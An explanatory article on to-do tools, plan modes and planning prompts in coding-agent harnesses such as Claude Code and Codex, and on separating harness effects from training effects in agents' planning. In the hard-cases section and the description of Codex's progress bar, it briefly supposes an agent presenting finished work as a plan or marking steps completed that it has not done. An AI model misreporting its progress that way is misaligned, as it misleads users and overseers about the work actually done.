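# Planning tools in coding harnesses and the question of whether training taught agents to plan

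## Coding agents, their harnesses and what is meant by planning

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code until it has finished a programming task. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor. The software around the model is called the harness. It builds the text the model receives, offers it tools, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Many coding agents write a list of steps near the start of a task and tick them off as they go. This habit might come from the model's training or from the harness, and readers can rarely tell which from the log of a run.

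In the invented log below, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The log follows a sample session in Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works*, with a to-do list added.

1. The agent calls a to-do tool with three items: run the tests, fix auth.ts, run the tests again. It marks the first as in progress.
2. It runs the test suite. Three tests fail.
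3. It reads auth.ts and the matching test file, then marks the first item completed and the second in progress.
4. It edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All of them pass.
5. It marks everything completed and reports that it has fixed the bug.

The list may be there because the user asked for one, because the model picked up the habit in training, or because the harness's instructions required it. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a research harness whose system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) contains this rule for any task of about three steps or more: "your FIRST action MUST be to call `update_plan`". An agent following the rule could leave exactly the log above, but so could an agent that makes lists without being told to. Anthropic's original session has the same working steps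 and no list. According to Anthropic, Claude Code supplies its to-do tools by default only to Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, so the same request to a newer model would normally produce no list.

### The agent loop

Agents of this kind all run much the same loop. The harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of Codex's prompt: a system message, definitions of the available tools, instructions for the particular model, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands may run), any standing instructions from the user or the project, the working directory, and finally the user's request. The tool definitions include one for `update_plan`, Codex's built-in planning tool, so the prompt mentions a plan before the model generates any text.

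The model then generates text, which may include reasoning and ends with either a request for a tool call or a final message to the user. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. Anthropic counts each round trip of output, tool call and result as one turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's narrower usage is more convenient for counting steps.

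The model retains nothing between queries, so the harness has to rebuild and resend the relevant history every time, a point Valente (2026) stresses in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. A to-do list therefore lasts only if the harness sends its text back, either in the accumulated history or, as in the harness of Fan and colleagues, as a fresh copy before each turn. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items, which may not preserve an earlier plan in full.

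Valente also wrote a minimal agent, Ark, with a central loop of 18 lines of Python and a system prompt of 33 lines. Ark can list files, read them, search them, run tests and finish, but it has no to-do tool. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, it solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks. Ten tasks chosen by Valente prove little about performance, but they show that the loop itself does not need a written plan.

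### What belongs to the model and what to the harness

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the harness as the layer of tools, sandboxes, memory, permission limits and feedback channels that turns a stateless model into an agent capable of long tasks. It distinguishes the harness from the model's internal capabilities, but lists planning as both a model ability and a harness mechanism. This is reasonable because the model usually has to come up with the steps, while the harness can prompt the model for them, store them and show them to it again later.

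A little notation makes the division more exact. Let a_t be the model's output at turn t, and o_t the result that the harness returns. Then

x_t = H(task, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

a_t ∼ π_θ(· | x_t)

Here H is the harness's rule for building the prompt x_t, θ is the model's weights, and π_θ is the probability distribution over outputs that those weights give for that prompt. Training changes θ, which stays fixed during a run. Whether a to-do list appears on the first turn depends on both θ and x_t, and we can't tell from a single list how much each contributed. Switching models in Codex can change both, because Codex comes with separate instructions for separate models.

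### How each stage of training could teach planning

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text and code. This includes tutorials, project roadmaps and bug reports with steps to reproduce the fault, and may by now include plans for coding agents. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers 85 plan files from ten open-source repositories, 54 of which have sections that set out implementation steps. The sample is lopsided, since 66 of the files come from one Salesforce repository, and a file's presence in public code does not prove that any model was trained on it. Still, a model could plausibly learn from predicting text what a plan looks like and that plans tend to precede work. Some of those files may have been written because a harness prompted for them.

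The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example runs from people or other models and train the model to reproduce the outputs in them. If the examples come from a harness with a to-do tool, the model learns to copy the to-do lists too, whether or not they helped in the original runs. It also learns to copy the order of work, whether or not that order helped. Developers can also add agent data earlier, during a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called mid-training, which is the subject of *daVinci-Dev* (2026).

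In outcome-based reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks itself, and training rewards it for the final result. The notation in *daVinci-Dev* is convenient here: a run consists of a problem description, a repository, a sequence of actions and observations, and a label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A test suite typically supplies the label. If the reward is just y, the simplest form of the training update follows the gradient

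∇_θ J = E[ y · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | x_t) ]

where J is the expected reward. In words, after a successful run training raises the probability of everything the model wrote during that run, the to-do list included. Practical methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score over several attempts at the same task, so that below-average runs push the other way.

The formula implies that if, from the same prompt, runs with a list succeed more often than runs without one, lists will become more common, even though nobody rewarded the lists themselves. In this sense, reinforcement learning could teach a model to plan. If lists make no difference to success, the pushes towards and away from them cancel on average, and the model keeps writing them about as often as it did after fine-tuning. If the training harness requires a list on every run, there are hardly any runs without one to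 compare with. Training can then do little to change whether the model writes a list, though it can still improve what the lists contain and how the model uses them. In all of these cases, the first lists have to come from pretraining, fine-tuning or a prompt, because reinforcement can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces occasionally.

### Four meanings of "the agent plans"

In the least demanding sense, an agent plans if it writes an explicit list of future steps in its log, whether or not the list affects what it does next. Such plans are easy to count, but their format, at least, can come entirely from instructions. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives developers a template for a planning document that it calls an "ExecPlan", and says that the term is arbitrary and that Codex was not trained on it. OpenAI credits a very similar document with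 enabling Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. An agent that writes an ExecPlan got the format from its prompt, though its skill in filling one in presumably came from training.

People also say an agent plans when they mean it works in a sensible order. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) divides bug-fixing into four phases: navigating to the relevant code, reproducing the bug with a new test, patching the code and validating the patch. To score the order of a run, it lists the step at which each phase first occurs, keeping the phases in that order, then divides the length of the longest increasing subsequence by the number of phases. In one example, the agent worked on reproducing the bug in steps 1 to 4, looked through the code in steps 5 to 7, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. The list is therefore 5, 1, 8, 10, its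 longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, and the score is 3/4. The patch did not resolve the issue. The score can be calculated even if the log contains no list of planned steps, so it measures only what the agent did.

A harness can also make an agent work in a sensible order. Liu and colleagues point out that the harnesses SWE-agent, OpenHands and Trae Agent all prescribe something like these four phases in their system prompts. Valente noticed that Ark sometimes patched files it had never read, and added a line to the prompt requiring it to read them first. Fan and colleagues' harness enforces this rule through its file-editing tool, which rejects edits to unread files. When they switch off the harness's planning component, the base prompt still instructs the model to explore before acting, read before editing and verify when appropriate.

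Plan-guided conduct is more demanding. It is action that would have been different had the plan been different. Let p and p′ be two plans that an experimenter can place in the same context x. Conduct is plan-guided if

Pr(actions | x, do(plan = p)) ≠ Pr(actions | x, do(plan = p′))

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the plan instead of waiting for the model to write one. Almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities a little, so the difference should also be of the right kind. If p puts a database migration before the tests and p′ puts it after them, the agent's actions should move accordingly. Since the definition compares what happened with what would have happened, a single log cannot establish it.

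The remaining meaning, a tendency to plan, describes the model rather than any one run. It is how readily the model plans across harnesses, including those that do not prompt it to. Estimating it takes many runs in several harnesses.

### Some hard cases

Suppose the agent in the invented log had fixed the bug first and then called the to-do tool once, with three items already marked completed. The user's screen would show the same finished list at the end. But this list names no future step, so it is a report formatted as a plan, and only the order of the calls shows the difference. A milder version, in which the agent finishes several tasks before marking them all completed, is probably common. The planning prompt of Fan and colleagues requires the model to mark each task completed as soon as it is done and adds "don't batch completions", which suggests that models sometimes do.

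A list can also come too early to be informative. On the first turn, the same harness inserts a reminder to write a plan before taking any other action, including opening a file. Unless the user's request supplies the detail, the resulting plan can hardly be much more specific than "find the bug, fix it, run the tests", and almost any competent run will match that.

An agent can also write a plan and then ignore it, but this can be difficult to recognise from outside. Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with four models released in 2024 and 2025. The harness supplied the plan in their runs, not the agent, but the difficulty is the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase, and did so more often on easier problems, which looks more like a sensible saving of effort than neglect. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the plan, yet its success rate fell substantially when the researchers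 deleted it. So the plan had some effect even on the model that followed it least. It may be easier to make the opposite mistake and credit a list that had no effect, because an agent can tick off every item on a list when it would have taken the same steps in the same order without it.

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the system prompt, Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch, in that order. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from navigation to the patch. The harness was identical, so the difference lies in the models, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to training. This is fair evidence that Devstral-small has learned an orderly way of working, but weaker evidence that it plans. A model that has learned to respond to a bug report with a failing test, and to a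 failing test with a patch, can get through all four phases by reacting to whatever is in front of it, without ever representing the later steps. Its behaviour would be guided by a plan only if an earlier step depended on a later one, such as if the agent wrote a particular test because of how it was going to check the patch.

A plan may also exist only in hidden reasoning. Bolin describes how Codex passes the model's reasoning from one query to the next as an encrypted block with a readable summary. In Bolin's example, the summary is a heading and the start of a sentence. The encrypted part could contain a complete plan that guides every later tool call, but someone reading the log would not see it. This could be the clearest case of plan-guided behavior discussed here. Anthropic states that its newer models track multi-step work without a written to-do list. Those models may be planning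 in hidden reasoning, or they may just respond well from one turn to the next. Researchers who remove a planning tool therefore have to consider displacement, in which the planning moves elsewhere, for example into hidden reasoning or a notes file.

### Which meaning bears on goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions because they lead to a particular outcome, and would choose different actions if those led to it instead. The claim that training made a model more goal-directed is about the model itself, so the relevant sense of planning is the model's tendency to plan. A model without this tendency can still write a plan when prompted, or take steps in a good order by following a learned routine. Acting on a plan is better evidence of the tendency, but a model that acts on a plan from its harness has so far shown only that it follows instructions.

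A model that writes lists in every harness but never acts on them has only acquired a habit of writing lists. A test of whether training taught planning should therefore compare checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after that training, measuring how readily each one forms plans and then uses them when nothing in the harness prompts it to.

Training might make a model better at planning on request without making it more likely to plan unprompted. Whether that makes the model more goal-directed depends partly on how the term is defined, and someone who only runs the model in a planning harness may not care. An agent can also pursue a goal without a plan. If it keeps editing and re-running code until the tests pass, it can be very persistent without looking more than one step ahead. A weak tendency to plan is therefore only modest evidence against goal-directedness, while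 a strong tendency to form plans and act on them would be considerably better evidence for it.

### Two benchmarks

Much of the experimental evidence comes from benchmarks that score the result of a run, not the planning in it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 human-verified GitHub issues from Python projects, and an agent's score is the share it resolves. Liu and colleagues warn that models may have seen these issues, or successful runs on them, during training, in which case a correct patch with few visible steps may reflect memory rather than skill.

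Terminal-Bench tests whether agents can complete tasks from start to finish in a command-line environment. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, so each is worth about 1.1 percentage points. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once per task and report that many of their comparisons on the benchmark were not statistically significant.

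## How to-do tools, plan modes and planning prompts work

A harness can get a model to write a plan in at least six ways. Five of them add text to the prompt x_t: a to-do tool's name and argument schema (the fields a call must fill in), the tool's description, instructions in the system prompt, reminders during the run, and the stored plan, when the harness sends it back to the model. The sixth is a permission rule, which acts on the model's output a_t by blocking edits until the model has presented a plan.

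Most products combine several of these, so switching off the to-do tool may leave other requests for a plan in place. How much is known about the exact wording of the prompts varies by product. Codex is open source, so anyone can read its prompts. Anthropic documents Claude Code's to-do tools, but outsiders know the prompts around them mainly from copies that users have made. Cursor's documentation mostly describes what the user sees.

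### What a to-do tool does with a list

Claude Code's to-do tool in mid-2025 was TodoWrite, which took a single argument, the complete list. calvinfo (2025), in *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code*, gives the schema from a session of 13 June 2025 that ran Claude Sonnet 4. For the failing tests in auth.ts, a call would look roughly like this:

```
{ "todos": [
  { "id": "1", "content": "Run the tests",       "status": "in_progress", "priority": "high" },
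  { "id": "2", "content": "Fix auth.ts",         "status": "pending",     "priority": "high" },
  { "id": "3", "content": "Run the tests again", "status": "pending",     "priority": "medium" }
] }
```

The tool has no field for a command or a file change, so calling it does none of the work it lists. Codex's `update_plan` is simpler. In the copy of Codex's prompt from 20 September 2025 in elifuzz's *codex* (2025), each item has only a step and a status, and the model can add an explanation to the call.

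OpenAI's *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, the commit that added this tool to Codex, includes the code that displays the plan. The code draws a tick, an arrow or a circle beside each step, and a 20-character progress bar above them. It fills the bar in proportion to the number of steps the model has marked completed, so one step of three fills seven blocks. It doesn't check those statuses against the files changed or the tests run, so a model that marked every step completed on its first turn would get a full green bar.

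Anthropic has since split TodoWrite into four tools. According to Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, TaskCreate adds an item, TaskUpdate changes one, and TaskList and TaskGet let the model read items back. When the model creates a task, the harness returns the task's subject and an ID. Only the ID is new information, since the model wrote the subject. Anthropic also says that Claude Code corrects field names that are nearly right before it runs a call, such as `id` where the tool expects `taskId`. As far as the published code and documentation show, these tools only store text and return it.

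To-do tools could still change how a run goes, because a list the model has written stays in every later prompt until the harness shortens the history. If the tools help, this is presumably how, and writing the same list in an ordinary message would help about as much. The format does affect how often the full plan reappears. A TodoWrite call rewrites the whole list, so the plan appears again near the end of the prompt whenever the model marks an item as done. A TaskUpdate call contains only an ID and the fields that change, so the full list reappears only if the model retrieves it.

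Some rules for using these tools appear only in the prompt text, and the tools' schemas don't enforce them. Both products have a rule that only one step should be in progress at a time. The TodoWrite description in calvinfo's copy includes the rule "Only have ONE task in_progress at any time", but the schema allows any status on any item, so a list with three items in progress would be a valid call. In elifuzz's copy, the description of `update_plan` sets the same maximum, but the status field accepts any string, and the three permitted values appear only in a comment. OpenAI's original display code handles each item separately, so it would draw three arrows for three items in progress. Either company may check the rule elsewhere in its code. The TodoWrite schema also doesn't enforce Claude Code's rule against marking a task completed while its tests fail.

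### Descriptions and system prompts

The TodoWrite description in calvinfo's copy is more than a thousand words long. It instructs the assistant to make "proactive" use of the tool when a task has three or more distinct steps, when the user gives several tasks, and after any new instructions. Eight short examples follow, each with a list of reasons or a brief explanation. The assistant makes a to-do list in four of them. The description also includes the advice "When in doubt, use this tool" near the end.

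The system prompt is more forceful. It tells the model to use the to-do tools "VERY frequently" and says that forgetting important tasks for lack of a list is unacceptable. Near the end, it adds, "Always use the TodoWrite tool to plan and track tasks throughout the conversation." This line has no exception for trivial tasks, although the tool's description has several. A model that wrote a list for a one-line fix would therefore be following this line but disobeying the tool's description.

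The examples also show when to write a list and what to put in it. When a user asks for a dark mode toggle, the assistant writes the list first and ends it with running the tests and the build. When a user wants a function renamed, it searches the code first and then lists the files. In a third example, which was in Claude Code's system prompt, the assistant starts with two items, runs the build, finds ten type errors and adds ten more items. This example demonstrates revising a plan in response to new findings, which is one of the more impressive things an agent can do with a to-do list.

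A prompt can suppress lists too. In the same copy, the instructions for making a git commit or opening a pull request forbid the model to use TodoWrite, although both tasks take several steps. So a missing list can't be attributed to the model without checking the prompt either.

One of the TodoWrite rules is "don't batch completions", and the planning prompt in Fan and colleagues' research harness, discussed earlier, uses the same words. Their prompt probably borrows from Claude Code's. If so, experiments with that harness are closer to commercial practice than its research origin might suggest.

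Codex's first planning prompt was short. OpenAI required the model to call `update_plan` at the start of the task, to call it again whenever it finished a step, to explain any change of plan, and to make a last call with every step completed. The commit note says that "this causes the model to use the new planning_tool", which is direct evidence from the developer, though OpenAI gave no counts. The commit also changed a setting that makes the tool available, so we can't tell from the note how much the instructions added to the effect of having the tool.

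Judging by elifuzz's copy, OpenAI had switched to a longer, less insistent prompt by September 2025. In it, OpenAI instructs Codex to plan when a task is non-trivial, ambiguous or has phases that depend on each other, and not to plan for simple requests. The prompt includes three "high-quality" plans with five or six fairly specific steps each and three "low-quality" plans with three vague steps each, along with an instruction to write only high-quality plans. The length and detail of a Codex plan therefore also depend partly on the prompt.

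The two products differed on when to tick items off. Claude Code's prompt forbade the model to finish several tasks before marking them completed. Under Codex's prompt, the model was supposed to mark each step completed before starting the next, but could mark them all at once if it finished everything in a single pass. An agent that does all the work and then ticks every box therefore breaks Claude Code's rule but may be allowed to do so under Codex's, so it would be a mistake to rank two models on this without looking at their prompts.

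In both prompts, one reason to plan is to impress the user. TodoWrite is meant to help the model "demonstrate thoroughness to the user", and `update_plan` "helps demonstrate that you've understood the task". A list written for this reason could be accurate without influencing the work. Anthropic now advises developers to enable the to-do tools for its newer models only if their own application reads the calls, for instance to log activity or display progress.

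Anthropic has been inconsistent about who makes the lists. In May 2026, *Todo Lists* said that the SDK, the kit for building applications on Claude Code's harness, "automatically creates todos", while the current documentation says that Claude creates them. Both describe the same process, in which the harness prompts the model for a list under certain conditions and the model writes the items. Two of the sample requests in *Todo Lists* also ask for a list outright. One is to improve a React application "and track progress with todos", so a user's request can prompt a list just as any of the six channels can.

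### Reminders and the returned plan

A system prompt sits at the start of a conversation, so in a long run tens of thousands of words can separate it from the model's next output. A reminder repeats the instruction near the end. *What makes Claude Code so damn good* (vivek, 2025) draws on Claude Code's network requests, recorded with a logger that vivek's colleague at the software company MinusX wrote. One recorded message begins "This is a reminder that your todo list is currently empty" and asks the model to create a list if the work would benefit from one and to ignore the message otherwise.

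The reminder also includes two instructions not to mention it to the user. Someone watching the conversation would see a list appear partway through without a visible request, and could easily think it was the model's own idea. The request is visible only in a record of the full prompts, like the one MinusX made. The same logs support calvinfo's copy of the prompt, since several of the lines vivek quotes match it almost word for word.

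In June 2025 Claude Code also had a TodoRead tool, which returned the current to-do list when the model called it. The tool's description included instructions to read the list at the start of a conversation, before starting new tasks, after finishing tasks, when unsure what to do next, and every few messages.

Codex does more to handle conversations that outgrow the model's context. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) lists six places where Codex inserted planning guidance while the tool was active: the base prompt, the instructions for collaboration modes, the instructions for subagents, the prompt for shortening a long history, a template for warming up a session, and the prompt for continuing a long-running goal. The later prompts also refer to the stored plan, which gives the model a short account of its progress without the whole history. Vaughan is an independent writer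 who works from OpenAI's pull requests, and OpenAI's own documentation may describe the details differently.

This channel mostly keeps an existing plan going, though it can start one if somebody else wrote the plan, as when a model resumes a colleague's session or builds from a saved plan. The channel can also break. In *Cursor does not use a to-do list*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that after a certain error the models can no longer see or work with the plan. Someone replied that this is a known issue and that lists may also fail to update or mark tasks as complete, or may show empty strings. The list on the screen can therefore differ from what the model wrote, and when a model neglects a plan, the cause may be a software fault.

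Disabling `update_plan` in Codex, the default from September 2026, removes the tool's definition, the code that handles its calls and, according to Vaughan, the planning guidance in all six places. It doesn't remove the user's own instructions. If a project's standing instructions include a line about updating the plan before finishing a step, the model still receives that line but has no tool for following it. Comparing Codex with `update_plan` on and off would therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and Codex's built-in planning guidance, but not the effect of any instructions the user had written.

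### Plan modes

A plan mode separates planning from editing. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes the one in Google's coding agent as a read-only mode that restricts the agent to tools that can search and read the code but not change it.

Claude Code's plan mode of June 2025 had a tool for leaving it, `exit_plan_mode`. Calling it prompted the user to approve the plan so that the model could begin coding. The tool had one required field, `plan`, so a model couldn't call it without writing a plan, or at least putting some text in that field. A plan written there therefore seems to be very weak evidence about the model.

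Plan mode reached the command-line version of Codex in v0.93.0, though DeepakNess, in *Plan Mode in Codex CLI is here*, had to turn on an experimental setting before it appeared. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* tells the model to work in three phases and "chat your way" to a very detailed plan. The model puts the final plan between special tags, and Codex displays it separately from the ordinary message. If the model calls the to-do tool, `update_plan`, in plan mode, Codex returns an error, so a researcher who counted `update_plan` calls would miss the planning done in this mode.

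OpenAI has changed what these plans contain by editing a few lines of the prompt. An early version required exact file paths and the exact names and signatures of functions. *Plan mode prompt (#10238)*, a commit that added five lines and deleted 13, replaced those requirements with a request to list important changes to types and signatures. It still required a title and explicit assumptions. Plans from before and after the commit would differ in detail even if the same model wrote them.

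In Cursor, the user turns plan mode on, or accepts a suggestion that appears when they type keywords indicating a complex task, so the software influences which requests get a plan. Cursor's *Plan Mode* lists the steps: the agent asks clarifying questions, researches the codebase and writes a plan, then the user reviews and edits the plan and clicks to build. Smith adds in *Introducing Plan Mode* that the mode gives the model new tools to create and update plans. Because the user can rewrite the plan before the build, the model may be following instructions that a person partly wrote.

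Outside plan mode, Cursor's agent also makes to-do lists for complex tasks and ticks off items as it goes. According to PraisonAI's documentation, which compares several products, the items can depend on one another.

Smith writes that starting with a plan has "significantly" improved the code at Cursor, but gives no figures. Any improvement might not come from the plan itself, because in plan mode the agent also asks questions, reads more of the codebase before it edits, and gets a person's corrections. In Codex it may also think for longer, since OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file, has a separate setting for reasoning effort in plan mode. A fair comparison would give an agent without a plan the same answers to its questions, the same reading and the same reasoning effort.

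### Plans in ordinary files

OpenAI's PLANS.md method doesn't need a planning tool. The developer adds one rule to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex reads, requiring an "ExecPlan" from design to implementation for complex features or significant refactors. A second file, PLANS.md, defines ExecPlans. The model then writes the plan to a file with the same tools it uses for code.

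PLANS.md requires every plan to have a progress section with a checklist, a section for surprises and discoveries, a log of decisions with the reason for each, and a retrospective. The checklist must reflect the actual state of the work at every stopping point, and the model should split a half-finished task into what it has done and what remains. A reader with only the plan and the current files should be able to pick up the work. While implementing, the model should continue to the next milestone without asking the user what to do.

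The agent has instructions to plan far ahead, record its reasons and persevere, so finding such a document in a repository doesn't show that it would do these things unprompted. OpenAI also chose the wording to get the model "to implement precisely what a plan specifies", so it requested close agreement between the plan and the later work too.

Disabling `update_plan` does not affect this method, so an experiment that removes the tool but keeps AGENTS.md removes only the simpler of the two planning systems.

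### Which product uses which channel

The table gives the date or version each entry applies to. Much less of Cursor's prompt text is public, so a dash for Cursor means unknown rather than absent.

| Channel | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and schema | TodoWrite (June 2025); four Task tools, by default on older models only (v2.1.268) | `update_plan` (2025); always on from 21 October 2025, opt-in from v0.152.0 | To-do list with dependencies; further tools in plan mode |
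| Tool description | Proactive use, three or more steps (June 2025) | Format and one-step rule only (September 2025) | – |
| System prompt | "VERY frequently", with worked examples (June 2025) | Planning section with good and bad plans (September 2025) | – |
| Reminders | Empty-list reminder (August 2025) | Guidance in goal-continuation prompts, by default until v0.152.0 | – |
| Stored plan sent back | Full list in each TodoWrite call; TodoRead, later TaskList | Prompts for shortening history and continuing a goal, by default until v0.152.0 | Build starts from the reviewed plan (August 2026) |
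| Permission rule | Plan mode with `exit_plan_mode` (June 2025) | Plan mode (v0.93.0) | Plan mode (August 2026) |

The October 2025 date comes from an OpenAI commit in *Agent IDE*, a public fork of Codex. The commit removed the setting that controlled the planning tool and registered the tool in every session. Version 0.152.0 came out on 1 September 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.152.0*). For the roughly ten months between these dates, Codex users had no built-in way to run the agent without the planning tool, so logs from that period contain hardly any natural comparisons between sessions with and without it.

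Claude Code's defaults depend on the model, so two models in the same version may have different tools. A model whose name Claude Code doesn't recognise gets no to-do tools by default. Researchers can give every model these tools by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS=1`.

### One request, turn by turn

Suppose a user of Claude Code in the summer of 2025 asks it to rename the setting `timeout` to `timeout_ms`, update the docs and run the tests. The run below is invented, but its instructions come from calvinfo's copy and vivek's logs.

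1. The harness sends the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's request and the empty-list reminder. By now it has asked for a list in at least three places. The model writes a TodoWrite call with four items: "Find every use of timeout", "Rename it to timeout_ms", "Update the docs" and "Run the tests". It marks the first as in progress.
2. The harness stores the list, displays it and returns a result. The model calls the search tool with the word `timeout`.
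3. The harness returns 14 matches in six files. The model sends the whole list again, with the first item completed and the second in progress.
4. The harness returns the updated list's result. Over the next several turns the model edits the code and then the docs, and the harness confirms each edit. The model resends the list after each of the two items.
5. The model runs the tests. The harness returns the output, in which two tests fail because they still use the old name. The model leaves "Run the tests" in progress and adds a fifth item, "Fix the two failing tests".
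6. The harness returns the new list's result. The model corrects the tests and runs them again, and the harness returns a clean pass. The model marks everything completed and writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

The model generated every word of the list, but the field names and status values come from the schema, and three of the four original items restate the request. "Find every use of timeout" is the only original step the user didn't mention, and the TodoWrite description includes an example in which the assistant starts a renaming job by searching for every occurrence. The fifth item looks like a sensible response to bad news, and it also follows two written rules, to keep a task open while tests fail and to create a new task for whatever is blocking it.

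The prompt could not have included which six files in the repository to change, which two tests failed or what was wrong with them. The model got these facts from tool results and had to connect them to the items on the list. We would judge its planning by how well it did this, and most of the evidence is in the searches and edits, which would be there even without a list.

### How often agents call these tools

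Few public counts show how often coding agents call to-do tools. The clearest evidence is a ranking in vivek's post of 21 August 2025, based on MinusX logs from a couple of months of use by one team. Claude Code called Edit most often, then Read, then TodoWrite. The post gives no totals for the three tools, so we can't tell how far TodoWrite was behind the other two.

TodoWrite ranked third, ahead of running commands and searching the code, which is striking for a tool that changes no files. But the prompt for these sessions included an instruction to use the to-do tools "VERY frequently", and we have no ranking from the same team without that instruction.

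Counting calls is also a poor way to compare versions. If a model follows the instructions exactly, a list of five items takes six TodoWrite calls: one to create the list with the first item in progress, then one for each item it completes, which also starts the next. With the Task tools, the same list takes 15 calls: five to create the items, five to start them and five to complete them. That is two and a half times as many calls for the same amount of planning. The share of runs with at least one list would be a better measure, broken down by model, harness version and number of steps in the request. The prompt's text would have to be reported too, since a single line in it can be an instruction to make a list in every conversation.

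## How the harness confounds claims about training

It is tempting to look at a coding agent's to-do list and conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model to plan. Written out in full, this argument has four premises:

1. The log contains a plan.
2. Nothing in the harness asked for the plan.
3. Before reinforcement learning, the same model would not have written the plan in the same harness.
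4. The plan guides what the agent does.

A log from a commercial product can support only the first of these. The opposite argument is that the harness must be responsible, because the lists disappear when someone removes the to-do tool. That argument also depends on comparisons between runs, which a single log can't provide.

### From a written plan to a claim about training

A reader can easily check that a log contains a plan by finding a list with at least one step that the agent has not yet taken.

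It is much harder to tell from the log whether the harness requested the plan. A user's view of a session usually leaves out the system prompt, tool descriptions and reminders, so finding no request there is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. Someone with a record of the full prompts can check, but the result tends to weaken the argument that training taught the agent to plan, because the default prompts in Claude Code in mid-2025, and in Codex for most of the year before September 2026, included requests for plans.

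Even a harness built for research can leave in a prompt to plan. When Fan and colleagues switch planning off, they remove the tool, its instructions, the reminders and the stored plan. But a separate feature, which stays on in every setting, prompts the agent to "step back and reconsider your plan" after it makes the same failing call five times in a row. A model that wrote its first list right after that message would have been prompted to plan, even though the experiment counts the run as having no planning component.

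The premise about the earlier model concerns a run that never took place, and people who use a product can't do that run because they have only the released checkpoint. The previous release is a poor substitute for the earlier checkpoint, since two releases may differ in size, pretraining and fine-tuning as well as in reinforcement learning. The premise could easily be false, because a model can learn to write lists from the example runs in fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

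If a model writes more plans after reinforcement learning than it did before in the same harness, training changed its behavior, whether or not the harness asked for a plan. But if the harness did ask, training might only have made the model better at following instructions. A model that ignored much of its system prompt before training and obeys nearly all of it afterwards will write more to-do lists in Claude Code, and also format its commit messages more reliably, but it may write no more plans than before in a harness that never mentions them. To show that training increased the model's tendency to plan, researchers need to find an increase when nothing asks for a plan.

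The remaining premise is that the plan guides action. Liu and colleagues describe a plan in a system prompt as advisory, since nothing enforces it and the model chooses each action from its current context. When they told Devstral-small to patch the bug before reproducing it, the model still tended to reproduce it first. The harness had written that plan, but nothing enforces a list the agent writes itself either. If a list matches the later actions, the list may have guided them, or the same habits may have produced both. The narrower claim that training taught the model to write plans doesn't need this premise, but it is much less interesting.

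### Four rates instead of one

The missing comparisons fit in a two-by-two table. Let Y(k,h) be the percentage of runs in which the agent makes a plan, with the tasks and the rest of the harness kept the same. The checkpoint k is 0 before reinforcement learning and 1 after it, and h is 0 when the harness's planning component is absent and 1 when it is present. For example, Y(0,1), or Y01 for short, is the rate for the earlier checkpoint with the component present.

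Two of the differences between these rates are effects of training:

T_0 = Y10 − Y00 (component absent)

T_1 = Y11 − Y01 (component present)

Two more are effects of the harness:

H_0 = Y01 − Y00 (before training)

H_1 = Y11 − Y10 (after training)

The interaction is the number of extra points that training adds when the component is present:

I = T_1 − T_0 = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

H_1 − H_0 expands to the same expression, so the interaction is also how many more points the component adds after training than before. A claim about a tendency to plan depends mainly on T_0, the effect of training when the harness doesn't ask for a plan. T_1 may include some improvement in following instructions.

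The component here is the whole bundle that Fan and colleagues remove, including the tool and the instructions, so they present their results as the effect of this persistent scaffold and not of planning as a way of reasoning. Separating the effects of the tool and the instructions would require more than four rates.

Suppose that, after training, two models both make plans in 95% of runs when the planning component is present. Their users would see them plan equally often.

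| | Prompt-driven model | Training-driven model |
|---|---|---|
| Y00: before training, component absent | 5 | 5 |
| Y01: before training, component present | 60 | 10 |
| Y10: after training, component absent | 20 | 85 |
| Y11: after training, component present | 95 | 95 |
| T_0, T_1: training effects | 15, 35 | 80, 85 |
| H_0, H_1: harness effects | 55, 75 | 5, 10 |
| I: interaction | 20 | 5 |
| Average training effect | 25 | 82.5 |
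| Average harness effect | 65 | 7.5 |

Before reinforcement learning, the prompt-driven model already planned in 60% of runs when the harness prompted it to. After training, it still plans in only 20% of runs when unprompted. The training-driven model hardly ever planned before training, even when prompted, and now plans in 85% of runs when unprompted. For both models, the two averages add up to 90 points, the whole rise from 5% to 95%.

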